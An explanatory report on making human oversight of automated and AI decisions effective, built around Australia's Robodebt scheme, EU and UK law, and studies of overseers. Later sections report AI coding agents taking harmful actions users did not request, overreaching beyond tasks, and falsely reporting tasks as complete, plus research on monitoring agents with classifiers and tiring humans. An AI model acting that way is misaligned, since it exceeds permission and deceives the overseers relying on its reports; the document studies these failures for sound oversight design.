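# Meaningful oversight, enforceable rules and independent review of AI systems

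## What oversight, rules and review are, and how each can fail

Organisations that let AI systems make or prepare decisions about people usually rely on three safeguards: oversight by a person who watches the system and can correct it, rules that bind those who build or use it, and review of their work by someone outside the responsible team. Governments used all three long before AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, one of the best-documented cases in which all three failed together, involved no machine learning.

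### The Robodebt scheme

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to raise debts against current and former welfare recipients. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations. The software followed fixed instructions that officials had written, which the commission called "a system of business rules" (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Anyone who knew the formula could therefore find its flaw by working through it on paper, which is rarely possible with a trained model.

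The formula averaged people's income. Employers report a worker's pay to the tax office by the year, while welfare recipients declared theirs every fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The software spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights of the year, or of whatever employment period the employer had named, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the average was higher, the department asked the person to explain the difference online. Without an acceptable explanation, it treated the difference as undeclared income and demanded repayment of benefits.

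Suppose someone earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost the job, and received benefits from January to June. The person truthfully declared no income in each of those thirteen fortnights. If the employer had reported the pay against the whole financial year, the average came to A$1,000 a fortnight, and the software flagged that amount as apparently undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits.

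Under the Social Security Act 1991, entitlement depended on a person's actual income in each fortnight, because the payments exist to help people in the weeks when they earn little or nothing. Officers had used averaging before, but sparingly, and usually where the recipient agreed that the pay had been regular. Human Services also had evidence that the method gave wrong answers. Its own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount that staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the commission's report that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet later released. (A difference need not be a large one, but 95% is a lot of differences.)

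The best figures for the damage come from the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the judgment that approved a class action settlement. The government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. SBS, the Australian broadcaster, gives a wider count of around 526,000 recipients. The Independent reported that later compensation brought the total redress to about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package containing the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Some people who received debt notices died by suicide, and the commission found that those deaths prompted no review of the scheme as a whole.

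### What happened to the people who used to check

Before 2015, a mismatch between tax and benefit records only started an inquiry. Compliance officers took up about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the most likely overpayments. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, required the employer to supply exact pay records. This account comes from the overview of the commission's report, reprinted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023).

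From September 2016, Human Services sent out 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. The expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process, so the designers left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters. Recipients had to catch any errors themselves and might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

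Many recipients never did that work. In 2015 pilots covering 2,600 people, about 60% did not respond to the department. Officials drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager decided not to send it. By 27 January 2017 the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

Some staff reported the problem. One compliance officer raised her concerns with supervisors in early 2016 and wrote to the head of the department a year later. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* reproduces a whistleblower's account from January 2017, which described officers as "not allowed to check" the automated results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied. The minister then brought back a manual step before any debt calculation that used averaging,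 but the averaging continued for more than two years.

### A clear rule that nobody enforced

The law was reasonably clear, and lawyers initially read it correctly. In late 2014 in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and legislation, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the Act. The minister was therefore briefed in February 2015 that the plan would need new legislation. By early March the officials preparing the Cabinet proposal had dropped any mention of averaging and written that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that one senior Human Services official had intentionally misled Social Services while the departments prepared that proposal.

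Recipients could appeal to a tribunal, and several tribunal members cancelled debts on the ground that an average proves nothing about actual income. Human Services followed the tribunal's orders in those cases but kept averaging in all the others. It could do this quietly because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that the method was not permissible, and the department never had the draft finalised. The practice ended in November 2019, some five years after the first warning from government lawyers. By then two recipients had gone to the Federal Court, and the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, had advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

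### A review that made things worse

In January 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against federal agencies, opened an investigation that was probably the best chance to stop the scheme early.

Social Services needed a legal opinion more favourable than the one from 2014. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's day-by-day record, a policy official telephoned an in-house lawyer on 16 January. The lawyer later recalled talk of finding a legal basis for averaging "as a last resort". That afternoon she emailed her supervisor that they could make an argument for the position. She received the written question two days later. Her eventual advice cited no statute or case in support.

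When the Ombudsman's staff pressed for any earlier advice, Social Services handed over the 2014 opinion and said Human Services had since changed the process to meet the lawyers' concerns. The Royal Commission found this explanation untrue. Officials also worked on the text of the Ombudsman's report. One told colleagues that the request for comments was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials ‘co-wrote’ Ombudsman’s report* (2022). The final version of April 2017 omitted the draft's questions about legality and endorsed the scheme's business rules as an accurate reflection of the law. Ministers and officials cited it against critics for the next two years.

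The departments and the Ombudsman were both at fault in the failed review of Robodebt. The departments withheld documents (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023). But the acting Ombudsman of the time testified that he had doubted the advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal (InDaily, *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry*, 2023). He could have settled the question that way but did not. The Royal Commission concluded that his report had given the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" (The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). A failed review can thus leave people worse off than no review, because the organisation under scrutiny can use it to answer critics.

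The consequences for individuals came late and were light. Nine years after the event, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a senior Social Services official had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It did not refer her for prosecution because key admissions could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

### What each safeguard is for

Four roles recur wherever organisations use AI systems. The *provider* builds a system or puts it on the market, and the *deployer* uses it in its own work. An *overseer* is the person whose job is to watch the system in use and to correct, override or stop it. A *reviewer* is a person or body outside the team responsible for the system who checks it against a rule or a claim. Regulators, auditors and ombudsmen can all be reviewers. In Robodebt, Human Services was both provider and deployer, its compliance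 officers were the natural overseers, and the Ombudsman was a reviewer.

*Oversight* means watching a system while having the power to intervene. *Control* means shaping or stopping the system directly, for instance by building a limit into the software. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates the two more sharply than most. It treats control as something that happens before or during operation to prevent failures, and oversight as something that happens afterwards or at the level of policy to detect and correct them. A fuel injector pump works too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers rely on control alone and set its limits in advance. That works because they can describe every relevant situation beforehand, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI system.

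The line between oversight and control blurs in practice, as Manheim and Homewood's example of a factory inspector shows. An inspector who rejects faulty products at the end of an automated line oversees the machinery, but the same act is control if one counts the inspector as part of the production system. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to managers, provided that they state it and say what the inspection is meant to achieve. The European Union's AI Act, which makes human oversight a legal duty for some systems, uses the word "oversight" broadly enough to cover a person who watches a live system and may override it. Such a person oversees while watching and exercises control when stepping in, and could not prevent anything without the means to step in.

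A *rule* is a requirement that binds the provider or the deployer. It is *enforceable* if an outsider can establish from evidence that it was broken and someone has the power to impose a sanction. *Review* is the check the reviewer carries out.

Oversight, rules and review serve different purposes. An overseer can correct a single case before the decision takes effect, including a case that no rule-maker foresaw. But a compliance officer who corrected one Robodebt file would have left the formula in place for everybody else. A rule can forbid the formula, and it binds the overseer's superiors even when obeying it means giving up savings they have promised. Someone must still check whether the rule has been broken. Reviewers do this by looking across many cases at once, with access to documents that the people in any one case never see. They depend on rules, because without one they can offer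 only an opinion, and on overseers, because the decisions they examine have usually taken effect by the time they report.

### In the loop, on the loop, and oversight in name only

A system has a *human in the loop* if no decision takes effect until a person acts. It has a *human on the loop* if it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The first arrangement is often safer, but both terms describe only the person's position in the process, not what the person achieves.

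Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the metaphor of a "human in the loop". It comes from the remote control of machines, where information flows from sensors to an operator and instructions flow back along the same circuit. In most decision systems, information arrives from many places and a decision goes out, but nobody is obliged to send the result back. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase has become a reassuring label, much as "green" did for polluting products. A deployer may also gain legally by pointing to a person somewhere in the process, because some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Manheim and Homewood make a similar complaint about systems in which the human is there "to check a box".

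Their remedy is to ask what effect the person has, which leads to a test: *if the system's output had been wrong, would this arrangement have changed the result?* If not, the oversight is *nominal*, meaning it exists on paper but could not change the outcome.

The compliance officers of 2014 would mostly have caught the error. For the worker who earned nothing from January to June, an officer would have asked the employer for pay records and seen that they showed no income for those months. Leaving the check to recipients worked only for those who received the letter, understood it and still had their payslips. The manual step of 2017 could catch some errors, but the average could still become a debt if no payslips turned up, so it was only nominal oversight of the scheme's central error. The tribunal changed the result only for the person who appealed. The Ombudsman's investigation changed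 some procedures, but the unlawful calculation continued.

Approval records cannot show whether an overseer passes the test. When the system is right, an overseer who studies the file and one who clicks "approve" without reading it leave the same record. Their records differ only when the system is wrong, and nobody knows in advance which outputs are wrong. The result is also rarely a plain yes or no, since most overseers catch some errors and miss others.

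### An invented benefits office

In an invented example, a benefits office (the deployer) buys an AI system from a software company (the provider). Each month the system produces 10,000 recommendations on people's claims, and 300 of them are wrong. The office has six overseers, and at first no recommendation takes effect until one of them has approved or changed it.

If the six overseers share the work equally, each handles about 1,667 recommendations a month, of which about 50 are wrong. An overseer who approved everything unread would be right 97% of the time, and few managers would see a problem in that figure. *Automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes this an easy habit to form. If all six did it, 3,600 wrong decisions a year would go out with a person's approval.

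The cause of the errors also affects who is likely to catch them. If the 300 errors are unrelated, overseers have to find them one at a time. If all 300 came from a single bad formula, as in Robodebt, each overseer would see about 50 of them scattered among more than 1,600 sound recommendations, and might take each one for a chance mistake. A reviewer with the full month's records would be much more likely to see the pattern. The rule, and who could enforce it, would then determine whether the office had to correct the formula or could keep fixing individual files as people complained.

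## Giving the human overseer real power over decisions

How the benefits office sets up the job strongly affects whether its six overseers catch any errors. They may have a button for rejecting a recommendation but be unable to use it because they cannot see the evidence, have stopped paying attention or expect trouble from a manager.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat oversight mainly as a way to reduce risk and conclude that an overseer needs four things to do this: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An overseer who entirely lacks one of them is ineffective, however strong the other three are. Each comes in degrees, and the paper leaves open how much is enough for a given job.

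*Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer of a factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. Overseers lack causal power if the stop button does not work or if nobody acts on their decisions. A deployer can ensure that overseers have this power by giving them a working control that changes or holds a result, and written authority to use it without a manager's consent.

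When managers discourage overrides, it is a sign that overseers lack causal power over decisions. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could formally change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025*, a report on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions. The advisers also had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override.

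*Epistemic access* means that the overseer knows enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The benefits office could provide it by showing overseers the claimant's original documents beside each recommendation, and by training them on real cases that the system got wrong. An overseer who cannot say what evidence would show a recommendation to be wrong probably lacks epistemic access.

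An explanation generated by the system is a poor substitute for that evidence. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their accuracy fell significantly when they saw a wrong recommendation with a simple, easily understood explanation. Overseers can also form their own view before they see the system's answer, so that it does not steer what they notice in the file. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think first partly counters this effect, though people then like the system less.

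*Self-control* is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping one's attention on the task. Lack of sleep can destroy it, and so can a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, connects this condition with giving overseers a stimulating task and some autonomy. An office might vary the work and let overseers set their own pace. A warning sign is a run of approvals made faster than anyone could have read the files. (Fatigue and workload are the subject of the next section.)

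*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce risk and gives proper weight to the people affected. Employers can undermine this without hiring anyone malicious, by giving an overseer duties that may conflict. For example, a personnel manager may have to both pick the strongest candidates and correct unfairness in an AI ranking. In experiments with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals, which the EDPS also describes, participants were no more likely to follow a fair system's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

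Small administrative rules also affect how freely overseers can reject an output. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who must file a report after each override may let an output stand when they lack a good explanation for rejecting it. The benefits office could ask for a short reason with every decision, so that approving is no easier than rejecting. Targets that count only the number of decisions are a warning sign. The EDPS cites Robodebt as an example, because management put the volume of debt notices ahead of their accuracy.

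Sterz and colleagues arrived at these conditions through conceptual work and did not test whether overseers who meet them catch more errors. They say that it will often take empirical research to link particular measures to particular conditions. The list is still useful for working out why oversight fails, because each missing condition needs a different fix. More training, for example, would have done little for a Polish adviser whose manager prohibited overrides.

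### Oversight at more than one level

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn the conditions into questions about a particular workplace. Their framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It divides the overseer's work into monitoring and intervening.

Monitoring can break down at three points. Suppose the system in the benefits office treats a one-off bonus as regular pay. The payslip that shows the mistake may be missing from the file. It may be in the file, but four screens away, where nobody looks. Or the overseer may see it and also mistake the bonus for regular pay. Better records would fix the first problem, a better screen the second, and better training the third. To intervene, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and a suitable action must be feasible at that moment. Few people will use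 an override that takes two hours of paperwork.

Gaube and colleagues also argue that effective oversight often needs several layers. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects a single output before it does harm. In *systemic* oversight, someone looks at many outputs together and arranges changes to the system or the work around it. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces legal and contractual duties. An overseer in the benefits office might correct the bonus error in one claim and report it. An analyst with the month's records could then find the other claims with the same error and have the calculation changed. If the office resisted, a compliance officer could insist on the change.

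The group also wrote a template for documenting all this and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, filling it in exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. This is decent evidence that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but it does not show that organisations using it make fewer wrong decisions.

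The EDPS is more sceptical about what any overseer can achieve. It wants deployers to presume that a system is in effect making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations, and to apply safeguards accordingly. It also rejects oversight as an excuse for using a defective system, and thinks some systems, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, should not be used at all.

### What the law requires

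Three sets of rules show how far legislators have moved from requiring that a person be present to requiring that the person have some power. The table's links between the AI Act and the four conditions follow Sterz and colleagues.

| Provision | What it requires or defines | Conditions it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(1) | No decision with legal or similarly significant effects based solely on automated processing, apart from three exceptions | Causal power, if courts look beyond mere presence |
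| UK GDPR, Article 22A | A decision is solely automated if no human involvement in it was meaningful | Causal power, understanding |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies | Understanding |
| Article 14(4)(b) | They remain aware of automation bias | Understanding, self-control |
| Article 14(4)(c) | They can interpret the output correctly | Understanding |
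| Article 14(4)(d) | They can decide not to use the system, or can disregard, override or reverse its output | Causal power, self-control |
| Article 14(4)(e) | They can intervene or bring the system to a safe halt | Causal power, self-control |
| Article 26(2) | The deployer assigns people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Understanding, causal power |

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allows solely automated decisions when they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention and contest the result. Because these rules cover only "solely" automated decisions, deployers can avoid them by pointing to a person in the process.

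The EU's highest court, the CJEU, made that escape harder in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and passes the score to banks. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank decides on the loan. A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases", the judgment said in a passage quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The court's main reason, reproduced in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, was that if only the bank's act counted as the decision, companies could get round Article 22 by splitting the work between them. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which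 applies even if nobody invokes it.

The benefits office should take this seriously. If its overseers accept almost every recommendation, a claimant could argue that the recommendation was the decision. That argument would extend the judgment beyond its facts, which concerned a score passed from one company to another, but the reasoning fits the office's case quite well.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled for drivers who had sought information from the ride company Uber about automated decisions. Uber pointed to its human reviewers, but the court found on the facts that their reviews were "only a symbolic act", according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The court held that Uber had wrongly refused information to three of the plaintiffs, but that a fourth had not sufficiently shown this. The law firm BDK Advokati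 concludes from the case that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

On the same day, the court ruled in a case involving Ola, another ride company. Ola's drivers had asked about their "fraud probability score", their earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Across the Uber and Ola cases, the court treated several such processes as automated decisions.

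The EU's AI Act approaches the problem from the other side, by describing what an overseer of a high-risk system must be able to do. It splits the work. Under Article 14 the provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and under Article 26 the deployer must assign suitable people. The split leaves room for failure in either place, since a well-designed stop button is useless to someone without the authority to press it. (A later section covers the Act's dates and fines.)

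Sterz and colleagues find Article 14(4) uneven. It names a stop button but leaves "properly understand" vague, and it singles out automation bias among many human weaknesses. It does not mention the system's inputs, which an overseer often needs to see to know that an output is wrong. Its measures apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". It includes almost nothing to ensure that overseers have fitting intentions, which is understandable in a law but leaves incentives such as targets and pay largely to the deployer.

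In the United Kingdom, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with a test of "meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has advised that involvement must be active rather than token, and that reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, which is close to the lesson from Amsterdam.

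But failing the test has different consequences in the UK and the EU. For most kinds of data, a UK deployer may make solely automated decisions if it informs people, lets them make representations and contest the result, and offers human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Under the EU rule, if a deployer's reviewers turn out to be symbolic, the decision is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies.

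### Approving every case, or stepping in

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person who only watches an AI system can protect the public better than one who must approve each case, though most people would assume the opposite. They compare the person who approves each case (in the loop) to a gate and the person who watches (on the loop) to a switch.

A person who approves decisions without reading them satisfies what GDPR Article 22 appears to require but protects nobody. The AI Act's standard of effective oversight requires someone who is prepared to intervene and in a position to do so. Baum and Laux conclude that such a person, standing outside the process, may offer stronger protection. They also see a conflict of roles when work can't continue without a person's approval, because being part of the process makes it harder to keep a critical distance.

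Some invented figures for the benefits office can be used to test the argument. Suppose the six overseers must approve each of the 10,000 monthly recommendations, and they catch 20% of the 300 errors, or 60. The office then lets each recommendation take effect after five days unless an overseer stops it. The overseers use the time they save to study 2,000 cases closely, about 333 each, and catch 80% of the errors in those cases.

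The result depends on which 2,000 cases they study. A random selection would contain about 60 errors, of which they would catch 48, fewer than before. If the office could choose cases so that the 2,000 contained half of all the errors, they would catch 120 of the 150. In general, the new arrangement catches more errors if

*share of errors in the studied cases × catch rate in those cases > catch rate when approving everything.*

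Here the selection must include more than 25% of the errors (20% ÷ 80%), which is only slightly better than chance. If the approvers had caught half the errors, it would have to include more than 62.5%, which is much harder. So the argument is strong if an office's approvers have stopped reading but fairly weak if they do the job well, and the office can't know which is true without measuring the share of errors they catch.

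A switch can also act on more than one file. If a single formula caused all 300 errors, an overseer with the power to suspend that type of recommendation could stop the remaining errors at once. An office could give approvers the same power, but they would be less likely to notice that the errors had a common cause.

There are two serious objections. The first is that watching is hard because, as Baum and Laux acknowledge, it demands sustained vigilance without the involvement of taking part in each decision. The second concerns the 8,000 cases that nobody studies. The EDPS warns that people whose cases fall outside a sample may suffer errors that go unnoticed. Where the system refuses or cuts a benefit, Article 22 would generally prohibit the decision unless a law authorised it. The office could therefore keep mandatory approval for refusals and cuts and let awards through subject to intervention,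 although a mistaken award can later become a debt.

Baum and Laux accept that the same person sometimes has to do both jobs. They recommend adding an independent, higher-level overseer or designing the system to flag when the approver's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. If the benefits office moved one of its six overseers to that higher role, the other five would each have 2,000 recommendations to approve instead of 1,667.

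### Setting limits before an agent acts

Both arrangements assume that there are separate decisions to approve or stop. An AI agent, a system that plans and carries out a task over many steps, may take dozens of small actions an hour. There would be little point in having the agent if a person had to approve each one, and a review of the overall pattern may come after the damage. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) propose that people also oversee the agent beforehand, by setting the terms on which it acts.

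One example is an agent that handles email and appointments for the head of a research group. In a given week it declines several meetings for sensible reasons, either because the time is taken or because the topic is minor. But most of the people it turns away are students seeking supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group would object to that pattern, although no single refusal was wrong.

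Baum and colleagues call the document that sets the terms a *normative agenda*. It has four kinds of content:

- purposes, such as answering routine mail, with priorities for when they conflict
- boundaries on the actions, data and contacts the agent may use, for instance a ban on forwarding unpublished manuscripts
- considerations for cases the rules do not settle, such as the importance of supervising students
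- triggers for handing a case to a person, such as an unfamiliar request or a high level of uncertainty.

Nobody can write a complete agenda at the start, so the user sets the terms, lets the agent work, inspects what it did and revises the terms. After seeing the week's refusals, the head of the group might add a rule that the agent must never decline a student without asking. People still step in during the work, but mainly when a trigger occurs.

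To make this possible, the software must let the user express reasons as well as fixed rules, keep records that a person can compare with the agenda, and put revisions into effect without retraining the model each time. Baum and colleagues doubt that deployed agents meet these requirements. They cite a live test in which researchers found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it was not. Such false reports are especially damaging here because inspection relies on accurate records. They argue that a high-risk agent should not be deployed until it meets the requirements.

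Under the AI Act, the deployer would probably have to write the agenda as part of its Article 26 duties, and Article 14 would require the provider to build a way to apply it into the system. It is unsettled whether a detailed agenda could modify a system so much that the deployer takes on the provider's duties.

This is a philosophical account, and nobody has yet shown that people who work this way prevent more harm. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and inspection records can end up being kept only for show. They also limit the account to one person supervising one or more agents, so it does not directly cover an institution such as the benefits office or several agents that negotiate with each other.

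### When the overseer takes the blame

Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation and responsibility, raised the more basic objection that the overseer may be there to absorb blame. She calls this a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest human operator protects the technology's reputation.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how easily attention can settle on the human overseer. A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the distraction had kept her from acting in time, but they also criticised Uber's system for doing too little to detect and counter such distraction. Blaming only the driver would have left that flaw in the system for the next driver.

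The four conditions partly answer the question. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, adequate knowledge and self-control, though they caution that legal responsibility may work differently. On this view, an overseer who lacked any of these was not morally responsible, even if the job description says otherwise. People in that position seem to notice it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash.

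Baum and colleagues suggest separating the duty to explain from blame. The person who set an agent's terms would owe an explanation for harm within their area of responsibility even if they had done nothing wrong. They would be blamed only if they could neither justify nor excuse what happened. A provider whose safeguards had failed would also owe a full explanation, so neither could avoid explaining by pointing to the other.

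The benefits office could apply this by recording what the overseer could see, how long they had and what they could change. After a wrong decision, it would check that record before judging the overseer. If the payslip was missing or the override did not work, the office or the provider would have to answer for the error. The EDPS similarly recommends asking, after a missed alert, why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage instead of why the controller failed to intervene.

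Elish's objection still holds to some extent despite all this. The deployer employs the overseer, designs the job, keeps the records and usually investigates first, and it might find the overseer convenient to blame.

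## How much a person can review before approval becomes automatic

An overseer with full authority and complete files may still have too many cases to read, and people with too many cases tend to approve out of habit. Some of the best measurements of this come from studying people who supervise AI coding agents, because the agents ask for permission often.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask the user before taking such actions. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an AI classifier checks the agent's actions and decides which ones to block. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change.

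Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. A classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

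The testers stopped only six commands that the classifier would have let through. If either could have vetoed a command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

Among ordinary users of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure proves little by itself, since most commands are harmless. But when Claude presents a plan for approval, users reject 39% of them, so they clearly do read some of what the agent shows them. (A rejected plan may simply be one the user dislikes, so 39% says nothing about how many dangerous plans people catch.)

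Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and they might have read more closely if their own databases had been at risk. Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an AI model graded the sessions, and the two groups may have been doing different work because users chose their own mode.

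An independent experiment by Yan (2026), reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found a much smaller difference between people and software. In it, 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Yan's figures imply that people who reviewed every action blocked roughly 60% of this overreach, and that an AI reviewer blocked roughly 54%. With so few participants, that gap could easily be chance.

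Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of this. Yan's participants saw only 18 requests, more than a third of which were bad, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep reading. The benefits office is closer to Anthropic's case, since only 3% of its recommendations are wrong.

Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described the same habit, saying they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review under time pressure. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users choose because they would otherwise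 face hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

### What earlier research found

Doubts about human checking are much older than coding agents. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) compared 41 policy documents that required or recommended human oversight with research on how people use algorithms. He concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, and that the policies make things worse by reassuring the public about faulty systems and shifting the blame for errors to front-line staff.

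Green cited evidence that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. But people also rejected good advice. Judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. Green cited one evaluation with more encouraging results, in which staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

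A later experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre found the second problem, the rejection of good advice, along with some influence from bad advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the study mentioned in the previous section, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 recruitment and lending professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made twelve choices between two applicants. About a third had no AI, another third received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which model they had.

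Participants did not follow either model very often. Even when a model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the model. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and say they did not find automation bias. The generic model still influenced choices, as participants who had it tended to favour men, while those without AI tended to favour women. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

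These overseers often disagreed with the system and still let its bias through. A high *override rate* (the share of outputs that overseers reject or change) is therefore poor evidence of good oversight. Green argues that an agency should improve a system that needs frequent corrections or stop using it, whereas some official guidance treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful involvement.

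Green's remedy is to put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, a government agency would have to justify in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not start without approval. If the evidence was insufficient, the agency would have to keep the algorithm out of the decision. The benefits office would thus need to show that its six overseers catch wrong recommendations before the first one affected a claimant. (The next section covers how to measure this.)

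This remedy looks more sensible given the later findings that neither professional experience nor a permission prompt guarantees a useful check. But Green's pessimism may not fully apply to the benefits office. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can verify at the time of the decision. An overseer who has time to read a payslip can often see from it that a benefits recommendation is wrong.

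### A model of an overseer who tires

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens when software decides which of an agent's actions to send to a person and the person gradually tires. The software scores each action for risk. It sends those above a threshold to the overseer and lets the others run. The overseer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already reviewed:

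*r(n) = max(m, 1 − s × max(0, n − C))*

Here *r(n)* is the chance that the overseer catches a dangerous action after *n* reviews, *C* is the number they can review before tiring, *s* is how much that chance falls with each further review, and *m* is its minimum. Turan sets *s* at 0.02 and *m* at 0.2. An overseer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

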